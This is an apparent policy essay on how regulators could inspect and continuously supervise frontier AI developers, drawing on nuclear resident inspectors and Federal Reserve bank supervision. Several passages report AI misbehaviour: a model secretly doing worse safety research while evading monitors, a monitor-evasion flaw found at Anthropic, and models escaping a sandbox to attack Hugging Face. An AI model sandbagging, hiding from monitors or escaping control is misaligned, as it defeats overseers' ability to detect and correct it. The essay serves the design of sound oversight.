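Companies will also worry that an outside expert who examines their model may work for a rival the following year. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols. The developer can object to an expert it believes isn't independent, but it can't veto the appointment.

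In the US, federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data a pesticide maker had given regulators, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. If the government promises to keep a company's secrets confidential and then reveals them, it may owe the company compensation. But a company that submits data knowing how the government may use it has a much weaker claim. Congress should therefore state in advance which agencies may see a developer's secrets, and for what purposes.

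A developer may also call a document a trade secret when it is merely embarrassing. Under the European regulation, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality separately and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. Any American law would need similar provisions.

### Would the US Constitution allow inspections?

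The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has held that it protects businesses too. An American inspector therefore can't always enter a developer's office just because Congress has authorized it.

The leading case began in 1975, when an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, visited a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho without having received a complaint about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let him in without a search warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court agreed with Barlow, although the statute authorised inspections without a warrant.

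The ruling was less of an obstacle than it sounds, because an inspector can get this kind of warrant without suspecting the business of anything. The inspector only has to show a judge that the business was chosen under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the visit can still be a surprise.

The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, where owners already expect the government to watch them. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers had inspected a junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections:

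- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and by limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

A frontier AI law could meet all three conditions and still fail, because a court would first have to accept that AI development is a closely regulated industry. That looks doubtful today, since AI developers have been subject to a few reporting laws for only about a year. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and declined to add hotels.

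The best argument for inspecting AI developers without a warrant comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld such inspections of mines. The Court reasoned that the age of a regulatory scheme can't be the only test, because then a new and very dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant. The government would argue the same about frontier AI. The argument is respectable, but it would be unwise to build an inspection system that depends on courts accepting it.

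#### A statute that would survive

Congress could avoid most of the uncertainty by requiring warrants and making them easy to get. The regulator would publish a yearly plan that chose companies by neutral criteria, such as the computing power they use, the abilities of their models and the time since the last visit. A judge would check that a proposed inspection fitted the plan, which would delay the regulator by perhaps a day. The statute could still include the limits from *Burger*, listing the systems that inspectors may examine and what they may copy, in case a court later accepted that no warrant was needed.

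The rules for documents are simpler. Courts generally enforce an agency's demand for records if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is reasonably specific and the records are relevant. *Patel* mainly requires that a company have a chance to challenge the demand in front of a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative judge, before it faces a penalty for refusing.

A company could delete logs while waiting for a hearing. In *Patel*, the Court said that an officer who suspected tampering could guard a hotel's guest register until the hearing. An AI law could similarly require a developer to preserve its logs from the moment it receives a demand, with a heavy penalty for destroying them.

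How judges would treat a demand to test a model is less clear. A test in which officials send questions over the internet and the company returns the answers resembles a demand for records. A test in which officials run their own software on the company's servers and alter the model as it works looks more like a search of the premises, and a careful statute would require a warrant for it. These legal questions don't arise when a company consents, which is why CAISI's agreements haven't raised them.

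### The company's own measurements

Even a regulator with all these powers will usually start with the company's own test results and monitoring tools, and rely on the company's staff to explain them. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions behind the rules it enforces, since developers still partly decide what counts as safe or as a conclusive test. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several research and advocacy groups object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

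Governments can check a company's use of computing power more easily than its test results, because training a model leaves traces in electricity use and data centre records. An official can confirm that a company ran a test and reported the score accurately, but still miss a danger that the test was not designed to find. Officials therefore need to design some tests of their own and run them on models that the company has not specially prepared for them.

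Honest companies can also miss problems. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. A regulator relying on those monitors would probably have missed it too.

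## Could inspectors be stationed inside AI companies, as at nuclear plants?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They work there full time, can go almost anywhere without warning, and answer to the government. No American or European regulator has similar inspectors at an AI company. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each briefly let outside evaluators work in their offices, and both companies' chief executives have promised to go further.

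### How resident inspectors work

The NRC's predecessor posted the first resident inspectors to plants as a trial in June 1974, and the NRC had assigned 20 by 1978, as Lochbaum recounts in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (2014). After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the NRC drew up a reform plan that called for at least one resident inspector at every site. That September it had only 40 inspectors on site, against a target of 49, partly because its staff were busy dealing with the accident. By 1981 it had inspectors at every operating plant. It now has about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

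Federal regulations require a plant's owner to provide office space and give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors still have to follow the plant's security and radiation rules. Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. These requirements are a condition of the owner's licence to run a reactor, whereas AI developers don't need a licence.

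On a typical day, an inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook, watches staff test or repair important equipment, and walks through parts of the plant. The inspector also checks whether the company has fixed the faults it has recorded and asks employees whether they have safety concerns. Inspectors sometimes work at night or on weekends. According to the NRC, resident inspectors also receive safety allegations from employees and give the agency its first assessment when something goes wrong.

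Inspectors usually live near the plant, so they could easily become friends with the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, makes them disclose any existing relationships, and moves them after seven years at most.

An inspector who finds a significant problem tells the plant's operators and NRC managers. The NRC then grades the problem by colour, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). Green means very low risk, and white, yellow and red mean progressively higher risk. The NRC also uses these colours to grade the figures that the company reports on matters such as safety equipment failures. A plant with a green finding gets only routine inspections, but any worse grade brings extra ones. The NRC can also fine the owner or order it to shut the plant down.

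#### Notice within hours

Two inspectors can't watch a whole plant, so its operators must also phone the NRC when certain events occur. The rule has long set three main deadlines:

| Deadline | Examples of events |
|---|---|
| One hour | The plant declares an emergency |
| Four hours | The reactor shuts down unexpectedly, or its licence conditions force operators to start shutting it down |
| Eight hours | Operators find serious damage to a main safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |

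Most of these events also require a written report within 60 days. The deadlines may change, because the NRC is revising 47 regulations under an executive order, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). In the letter, the committee questions whether the agency has assessed the combined effect of the revisions on safety.

A nuclear plant has eight hours to report damage to a safety barrier, but that period starts only when somebody finds the damage. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, finding it took at least four years.

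### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, while Davis-Besse was shut down for refuelling, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head, a steel lid more than six inches thick that holds in hot water at very high pressure. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Acid had leaked through cracked tubes in the head and eaten away the steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick.

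The lining was not designed to hold back the pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed too, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

There were many signs of trouble. Unexplained leakage from the cooling system rose in 1998. The company repaired a faulty valve the next year, but the leak remained at least twice as large as before the rise. The building's air coolers had seldom needed cleaning, but between late 1998 and May 2001 staff had to clean boric acid off them 28 times. The acid also clogged radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the monitors' filters collected rust, which meant that steel was corroding somewhere.

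The resident inspectors knew about much of this. They discussed the leakage in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999, and they wrote in the last one that nobody knew where the rust was coming from. A company official said that during the 2000 refuelling he showed one of them photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector didn't remember the photographs and told GAO that he wouldn't have considered the condition significant at the time. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the senior resident inspector knew there was acid on the head but didn't tell his supervisor or follow it up.

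Both investigations concluded that the NRC could have prevented the damage. The inspectors didn't know what the acid and rust could mean. The NRC expected leaking water to flash into steam and leave dry crystals that do little harm, but tests had shown that liquid acid could eat through about four inches of steel a year. Some NRC staff knew about these tests, but most did not. A regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refuelling hadn't heard of the agency's own warnings about acid corrosion.

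The official limit on leakage was also misleading. The plant stayed well below the one gallon a minute allowed for unidentified leakage, so officials saw little reason to worry. The company later calculated that most of the damage came from a leak of about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Its regional office was busy with plants that had worse records, and the post of senior engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for long periods. After April 2000, a new inspection system gave Davis-Besse only green ratings. The system also kept minor issues out of inspection reports, so the leak no longer appeared in them.

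The inspectors assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the vessel head before restarting the reactor in 2000. The company's records indicated that it had done so, but it had left some of the acid in place to stay on schedule. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted to prosecutors that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001 when they argued that the plant was safe to keep running.

By then the NRC suspected cracks, because similar reactors had them, and it had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December 2001. But officials thought they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the plant and looking. They compromised and let the plant run until mid-February.

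### What an inspector needs besides a desk

Resident inspectors are useful despite Davis-Besse, which is one failure in a programme that has run for about 50 years. Nobody can count the accidents they have prevented, but being on site gave the NRC almost all the clues it needed, including some it would never have found in a scheduled report. The NRC failed because the people who saw the clues didn't understand them and the information never reached anyone who would have.

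This is hard to fix. Lochbaum cites a 2014 survey in which only 52% of resident inspectors felt they got timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions. One in five couldn't easily find the right person to ask at headquarters. When Lochbaum taught reactor technology at the NRC, one student had joined the agency after working on one type of reactor for 30 years and was learning to inspect the other type.

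In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, together with others, will cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. These inspections had taken about 2,000 hours a year at each site. The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to the industry's improved safety record, and it will keep two resident inspectors at every plant.

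The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), explains that the NRC dropped five of the resident inspectors' procedures, with which they had found few problems, and moved the most important requirements into other procedures. That may be sensible, but a procedure that rarely turns up problems may cover a rare but severe danger. In 2000 the NRC discontinued its procedure for inspecting plants' control of acid corrosion because inspectors had rarely had time to use it, and the hole at Davis-Besse was discovered two years later.

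### Whom would governments send into AI companies?

Martino Lena mentions Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier companies. This would probably need either a new law or the companies' consent. Most of the companies' offices are in the United States, where European officials have no power to demand access.

In the September 2026 essay *Send them in*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht proposes that a few independent evaluators from an outside organisation, rather than government officials, should always be inside each leading company. They would read internal messages, search logs, ask to speak to executives and investigate incidents. They would also be able to contact directly someone in government who could intervene.

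Leicht gives four reasons for not sending officials:

- The US government doesn't have enough people who can do the job.
- Several departments are fighting over AI policy, and if one of them builds up a team of inspectors and then loses the fight, the team's expertise may go to waste. Outside evaluators can work for whichever department wins.
- Evaluators already know the companies' safety staff. If officials joined an internal messaging channel, Leicht expects, it would go quiet.
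- Having government officials permanently inside private companies is too intrusive, and resembles the Chinese Communist Party's practice.

The shortage of skilled officials is the most convincing of these objections, especially after Davis-Besse. The prediction that staff won't talk to officials is weaker, because nuclear workers do bring safety allegations to resident inspectors. Leicht's concern about intrusion is reasonable, but an evaluator who reports to the White House on request may not seem much less intrusive to the company's staff.

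Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. The essay therefore suggests that the White House tell the companies what it wants, since they are unlikely to risk a fight with it. Leicht admits this is an objectionable way to govern. The arrangement would also leave the evaluators with no right to stay if the next administration lost interest.

The third proposal comes from a company, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing access", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). They would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Amodei sees the evaluators as key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they have announced. OpenAI's Sam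 Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. These are promises, so the companies can still decide when evaluators arrive and leave.

#### The embedded assessments paper

Charnock and colleagues work out the terms such evaluators would need. They want them to cover at least three subjects, all concerned with how companies use AI internally:

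- Monitoring, meaning whether the company would detect an AI agent doing something harmful, and whether anyone would review the alert in time.
- Security controls and permissions, meaning what the agents can reach and whether they can break out.
- Alignment, meaning whether models develop dangerous tendencies during training or use, and whether the company's methods for preventing this will still work on more capable models.

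Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, including access to systems, documents and staff. This is close to the NRC's standard. If the company refused a request, it would have to give the evaluators a specific reason.

The assessment would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information before publication, but not findings that merely made it look bad. It would then state publicly which recommendations it accepted, how it would carry them out, and why it had rejected the rest.

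Evaluators would take their findings to a named senior employee, and then to the board if the problem was serious or the company didn't fix it. As a last step, they would tell a government body, but only about particularly serious or unresolved concerns that the company's own governance had failed to address. The paper recommends this last step as an extension to its basic plan, because companies may be less willing to host evaluators who can report them. This is the plan's biggest weakness for a government that wants to learn about dangers early, since officials would mostly read the same edited report as everyone else, up to three months late. A law could fix this by requiring evaluators to send the regulator an unedited copy and alert it immediately to anything urgent.

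#### What the first visits found

There have been two such assessments so far. In March 2026, one evaluator from the nonprofit METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could disguise an agent's activity so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A separate bug left agents unmonitored if other agents had started them. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of learning about it.

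In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, four more than planned. With about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, they relied on AI tools that were often unreliable, at a cost of about $400,000. They couldn't question the model involved, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

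The Anthropic visit is the better evidence for embedding inspectors. A specialist found in three weeks what the company's own staff had missed, whereas inspectors without the right knowledge missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse for years. But Anthropic had invited METR and agreed on what METR would examine. Neither visit shows what evaluators would find at a company that wanted to hide something.

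### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

An inspector can learn a lot by walking around a nuclear plant, where steam, rust and tired operators are visible, but much less by walking around an AI company, where the evidence is in logs, code and internal messages. A regulator with the right connection could read much of that evidence remotely. Charnock and colleagues accept that remote assessment is possible in theory, but prefer sending people to the site. Companies can safely show more to someone using a company laptop in a locked room than to someone connecting over the internet. People on site can also ask quick follow-up questions, or notice that the staff's account of a safeguard doesn't match the written one.

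With evaluators present, employees might also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. The evaluators would inevitably overhear trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety.

The lack of agreed measures of safety is a more serious problem. A nuclear inspector can compare a leak with an official limit, although AI has few such limits and developers mostly choose their own measures. OpenAI, for example, reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Like the leakage limit at Davis-Besse, the figure was reassuring and didn't measure what mattered. Inspectors at AI companies would therefore have to investigate unexplained changes instead of checking numbers against a threshold, which takes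 more skill.

A reactor's design stays largely the same for decades, so an inspector can get to know it, but an AI developer may change its models, its agents' permissions and its monitoring within weeks. The findings of a short visit soon go out of date, which is a good reason for inspectors to stay.

AI has fewer sites to inspect than nuclear power. Ten inspectors at each of five frontier developers would come to 50 people, a third as many as the NRC has stationed at nuclear plants. The difficulty would be finding 50 people with the right skills and persuading them to work for a regulator.

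### A week inside an AI company

Suppose a government inspector works at a developer whose staff use thousands of AI agents to write code and run experiments. In three weeks, METR could test only part of one company's monitoring, so an inspector with one week would have to rely on samples. Most of the tests below come from Charnock and colleagues' lists of what evaluators could examine.

On Monday the inspector reads what has changed in the past week: which new models staff are using, which agents have new permissions, and which safeguards engineers have altered. One agent can now launch training runs by itself. The inspector asks who approved this and what would stop the agent from using more computing power than its task needs.

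On Tuesday, the inspector tests the monitors by sending simulated misbehaviour through the live system and measuring how much of it they catch. The simulated misbehaviour is labelled so that staff can filter out the resulting alerts. The inspector then checks whether an agent could avoid the monitors by disguising its activity, as METR found one could at Anthropic.

The next day, the inspector checks containment by telling a capable model to try to escape from one of the company's isolated test environments. If it gets out, the inspector records how it escaped and how long the company took to notice.

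On Thursday the inspector picks 50 alerts from the past month and traces what happened to each one. Automatic filters may have discarded some before anyone saw them, and others may have gone unreviewed for days. The inspector also compares the company's internal incident log with its reports to the government, looking for incidents it should have reported but didn't.

On Friday the inspector attends a meeting about whether staff should start using a more capable model, and notes who objects and how managers answer. Afterwards, the inspector asks some alignment researchers whether their methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. Before leaving, the inspector calls a specialist at headquarters about anything nobody can explain, even if the company's figures look normal.

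## Could AI companies be supervised continuously, as banks are?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises each of the largest American banks year-round. Its supervisors read the bank's internal reports, meet its managers and choose what to investigate. They can do much of this from their own offices, so the approach may suit AI companies, whose evidence is mostly digital, better than the nuclear approach. But when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors already knew about many of its problems and hadn't made it fix them.

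### How the Fed watches the largest banks

Small banks get a full examination about once a year, while the largest get what the Fed calls continuous monitoring. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works at the New York Fed, the regional branch that oversees most of the biggest firms. Each firm has its own supervisory team, which can ask for any report or data the firm produces. The team receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures on the firm's business and risks. It is especially interested in reports written for the firm's own managers and directors, because these reports show what the decision-makers knew.

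The team also meets people at every level of the firm. Its head meets the chief executive and board members, while its specialists meet the managers and risk staff who work on their subjects. Supervisors often ask several people the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem. They may also ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision and what analysis they did beforehand.

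If something needs a closer look, the team can request extra data and test individual transactions, or start a formal examination, which ends in a written report to the firm. The Fed also examines the same subject at several firms at once, making it easier to see which have fallen behind. In its stress tests, it applies the same hypothetical recession to large banks and estimates whether each would have enough capital to survive.

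In 2014 the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms had 8 to 21 members, with an average of 12. Adding about nine specialists in particular risks brings the average to about 21 people per firm, slightly above the 15 to 20 often cited for each of the eight largest American bank groups that year. The Fed has since been cutting supervisors. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told staff that the supervision division in Washington would shrink from nearly 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026.

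By 2014, the New York Fed had cut the share of hours its teams spent at the firms they supervised from about 90% to about 55%. It was moving the teams back to its own offices because remote access to firms' systems had improved and it wanted its analysts to share information and stay independent. An AI supervisor could also work mostly from its own offices and visit the company for tests that involve model weights.

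Each of the Fed's methods has a plausible AI version:

| Method in banking | What an AI supervisor could do |
|---|---|
| Daily to quarterly data | Receive daily counts of alerts about AI agents, and of how many a person reviewed |
| Meetings at every level | Meet safety researchers every week and the board every quarter |
| Deep examination | Spend two months testing whether an agent could hide from the company's monitoring |
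| Comparison across firms | Ask every developer in the same month how long serious alerts wait for a response |
| Stress test | Give every developer the same scenario, such as an agent copying passwords on a Saturday night, and see who notices and when |

### The British duty to speak up

Supervisors can't ask about something they have never heard of, so British financial rules require firms to report some information without being asked. Under Principle 11 of the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two main regulators, a firm must disclose anything about itself "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". The other, the Prudential Regulation Authority, has an equivalent rule. Since 2016 senior managers at banks have also had this duty themselves, and the regulators can fine them or ban them from the industry for breaching it.

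A supervised firm's duty to inform its regulator covers even legal plans, if the firm should know that the regulator would want to hear about them. In 2010, the insurer Prudential was planning to buy AIA, a large Asian insurer, and kept the plan from its regulator, partly because it feared a leak. The regulator learned of the plan only after the press did. In 2013 it fined Prudential £30 million and publicly censured the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam.

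A similar duty would have simplified the argument over the Hugging Face breach. Under the British test, California officials would have asked only whether a regulator would reasonably expect to hear that a model had escaped and attacked another company, which it obviously would. The duty could also cover near misses, abandoned tests and serious disputes within a safety team, which are hard to fit into a list of reportable events.

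The drawback is vagueness. British banks can consult years of guidance and past cases, or phone their supervisor. A new AI regulator would have to publish examples and answer companies' questions quickly. Banning executives would also require a new law, because nobody currently needs a regulator's approval to run an AI company.

### Four million suspicious activity reports

A vague duty with heavy penalties can also produce more reports than anyone can use. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects them, had about 300 staff and received about 4.6 million reports in fiscal 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day. Britain's National Crime Agency received more than 850,000 such reports in the year to March 2023.

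In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks that had filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity the previous year. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. That figure may understate their value, because the banks would like to file fewer of them and because a report can be useful even if nobody contacts the bank about it. Investigators who already have a suspect can search the archive of reports, but the archive is a poor way to alert them to new suspects.

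Banks file so many reports because they risk large penalties for failing to report and usually none for sending useless reports. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering. An AI law that punished only missing reports would create the same incentive. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, but their monitoring software could flag millions of events and AI could write up each one. A supervisor who knew a developer well could tell it which reports to stop sending, which FinCEN can't easily do for thousands of banks.

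### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-term securities. In 2022 rising interest rates reduced the value of these securities, and customers started to withdraw money. On 8 March 2023 the bank's parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed the bank that day.

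The bank then had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices to fix a problem), about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review.

| Date | What supervisors knew or did |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank moved into the Fed's programme for firms with over $100 billion in assets, and its team then grew from about 8 people to 20 |
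| November 2021 | They issued six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals, but kept rating it satisfactory on this |
| May 2022 | They told the bank that its risk management was "not effective" |
| From July 2022 | The bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals |
| August 2022 | They downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | They issued a finding about how it modelled interest rate risk |
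| February 2023 | Staff told the Fed's board that the bank had "significant safety and soundness risks" |

The supervisors were less well informed than the number of findings suggests. Of the 31 findings the Federal Reserve lists, about a dozen concern technology and information security, and only one concerns interest rates. In 2020 and 2021, supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but had raised them only as advice. A long list of findings can hide the most important one, and this could easily happen at an AI company with hundreds of minor security flaws.

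#### Why they didn't act in time

Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its management and risk controls. The bank failed before they delivered it. The review gives several reasons for the slow response:

- **The old rating.** The new team inherited a satisfactory rating from July 2021. When it found basic problems that November, staff wondered whether it was reasonable to change the rating so soon.
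- **Consensus.** The San Francisco Fed had the authority to rate the bank, but in practice its supervisors sought agreement from staff in Washington.
- **Pressure for more evidence.** Staff felt that the Fed's leaders wanted to reduce the burden on banks and expected more proof before supervisors acted. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's technology because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it.
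- **Staffing.** Scheduled supervision hours at the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly.
- **Looser rules.** In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its tougher supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

The bank also made its own measurements less useful. It had exceeded its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk. When it failed its withdrawal tests, it switched to less conservative assumptions. An AI developer whose model crossed a danger threshold could similarly decide that the test had been too strict. A supervisor should treat a change in how a company measures risk as a warning sign, especially if it comes just after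 a bad result.

A Fed stress test might not have helped. The bank's first test was not due until 2024, and the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low or falling interest rates. A supervisor who gave every AI company the same scenario could likewise miss a danger the scenario left out.

#### A second review

In September 2026, Bowman announced the first results of another review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). Supervisors had known about the bank's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). Campbell points out in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026) that the preliminary report mostly assesses three earlier government reviews.

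Both reviews have a problem with independence. Fed staff wrote the first one about their own institution. In a letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questioned the choice of a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, for the second. The firm appears to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the former Fed official who designed the looser rules of 2019, and Bowman voted for those rules. Even so, both reviews found that supervisors knew about serious weaknesses and did too little about them.

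The Fed is reorganising its supervision into five regions, each with one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Clearer responsibility could speed up decisions. But the Fed also plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply. In its 2023 review, the Fed blamed a similar earlier change for weakening the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

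The main lesson for AI supervision is that a supervisor can learn of a danger and still fail to prevent the disaster. A similar delay would matter even more in AI, since a developer can train and start using a new model in less than the seven months the Fed spent on its draft agreement. An AI supervisor would need deadlines for its own decisions as well as for the company's repairs.

### The case for supervising AI developers

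Wills proposes a law barring companies from training models above a certain level of computing power unless they accept supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports, then ask for more information about anything that worried them, read internal documents and sit in on meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

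Continuous supervision would let a government learn about AI before writing detailed rules for it. Many of the worst risks are still speculative, so supervisors could gather evidence and give informal advice while the risks looked low, then step in more forcefully if they grew.

Continuous supervision is expensive, and few industries have anything like it. Banking and nuclear power share several features that help to justify it, and frontier AI has them too:

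- **Companies can game predictable checks.** A developer can train a model to pass tests it knows in advance, but it can't prepare as easily for a supervisor who may ask for anything.
- **The companies are hard to understand.** A visitor may need weeks just to learn how a developer's agents, permissions and monitoring fit together. A permanent team has to learn this only once.
- **Safety can deteriorate quickly.** A bank can fail in two days, and an AI company can give thousands of agents new permissions in an afternoon.
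- **A failure could be catastrophic**, which makes a large supervision budget easier to defend.
- **There are only a few companies.** A government could afford a dedicated team for each of the handful of developers at the frontier, but not for every company that builds AI products.

These features don't prove that supervision works. Banking and nuclear power may be supervised partly because their disasters frightened the public. The argument about speed is the most persuasive, because many existing checks on AI are tied to a model's release. Those checks come too late if the model escapes, sabotages the training of its successor, or is stolen by a spy while the company is still using it internally.

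*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Under such laws, officials could look at what a developer was doing on any day, whether or not it was about to release anything.

### Watching the whole industry

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors concentrated on individual banks and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. AI companies also share cloud providers, software tools and training data. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early warning system for the whole industry that would cover the models companies use internally.

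Companies, outside testers and government evaluators would send a government clearing house reports of dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws such as backdoors. The clearing house would pass each report to a group of experts in that type of threat, who would already have a plan for responding, such as cutting a model off from the network. It would also look for patterns across companies that no developer could see alone. For example, if the same trick got past the safeguards of two developers' models within one reporting period, officials could warn the other developers.

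The second part of the proposal borrows from the capital rules for banks, which make a bank with riskier assets hold more capital. A developer with a riskier model would need stronger safeguards, such as tighter network isolation, more audits or slower deployment. Mehta would set these using three measures:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** estimates how much damage a model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can reach.
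- **Cumulative red-team hours** count the time experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and deeper access. Using Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access counts as much as five hours with the public version.
- **The alignment robustness score** measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to trick it or give it long tasks.

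The requirements would tighten when models across the industry were improving unusually fast, because that is when companies have the least time to test their models and are most tempted to race each other.

The first measure would underrate models in sealed test environments. These models can reach almost nothing, so multiplying by reach would make even the most capable one look nearly harmless. OpenAI's models were in an environment like that before they attacked Hugging Face. To address the low scores, Mehta sets a minimum reach score for highly capable models, but someone would have to decide how high to set it.

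The clearing house is the more promising half of the plan because it could start without agreement on how to measure risk. Mehta suggests housing it in two parts of the Commerce Department, with the Bureau of Industry and Security receiving reports and CAISI (now called CAISSI) doing the technical work. Mehta acknowledges that neither has the power to require reports, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

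### What could go wrong

#### Nobody agrees on how to measure the risk

Bank supervisors, like nuclear inspectors, have official limits to check against, but AI supervisors would have few. Mehta accepts that the proposed measures are estimates and could give false reassurance. A company's accounts have to balance, which helps an auditor spot errors, but there is no similar check on claims about what a model can do. Central banks can also lend to a bank in trouble, while no institution could undo the spread of an escaped model.

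Agreed measures can mislead too. Silicon Valley Bank's deposits looked stable by a measure that supervisors commonly used, although they were concentrated in large, uninsured accounts whose owners could withdraw their money at any moment. Companies also learn to manipulate measures. Some banks made their assets look safer by choosing favourable assumptions, so the latest international rules limit how much a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. The lack of a good measure for AI is a reason to prefer supervisors' judgment to a rigid rule, but it also makes that judgment harder to check.

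#### Supervisors would have power without clear rules

Wills acknowledges that supervisors with broad discretion may make arbitrary or biased decisions, and that companies may not know how to comply. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, notes that supervisors sometimes face limited accountability but often use their power effectively.

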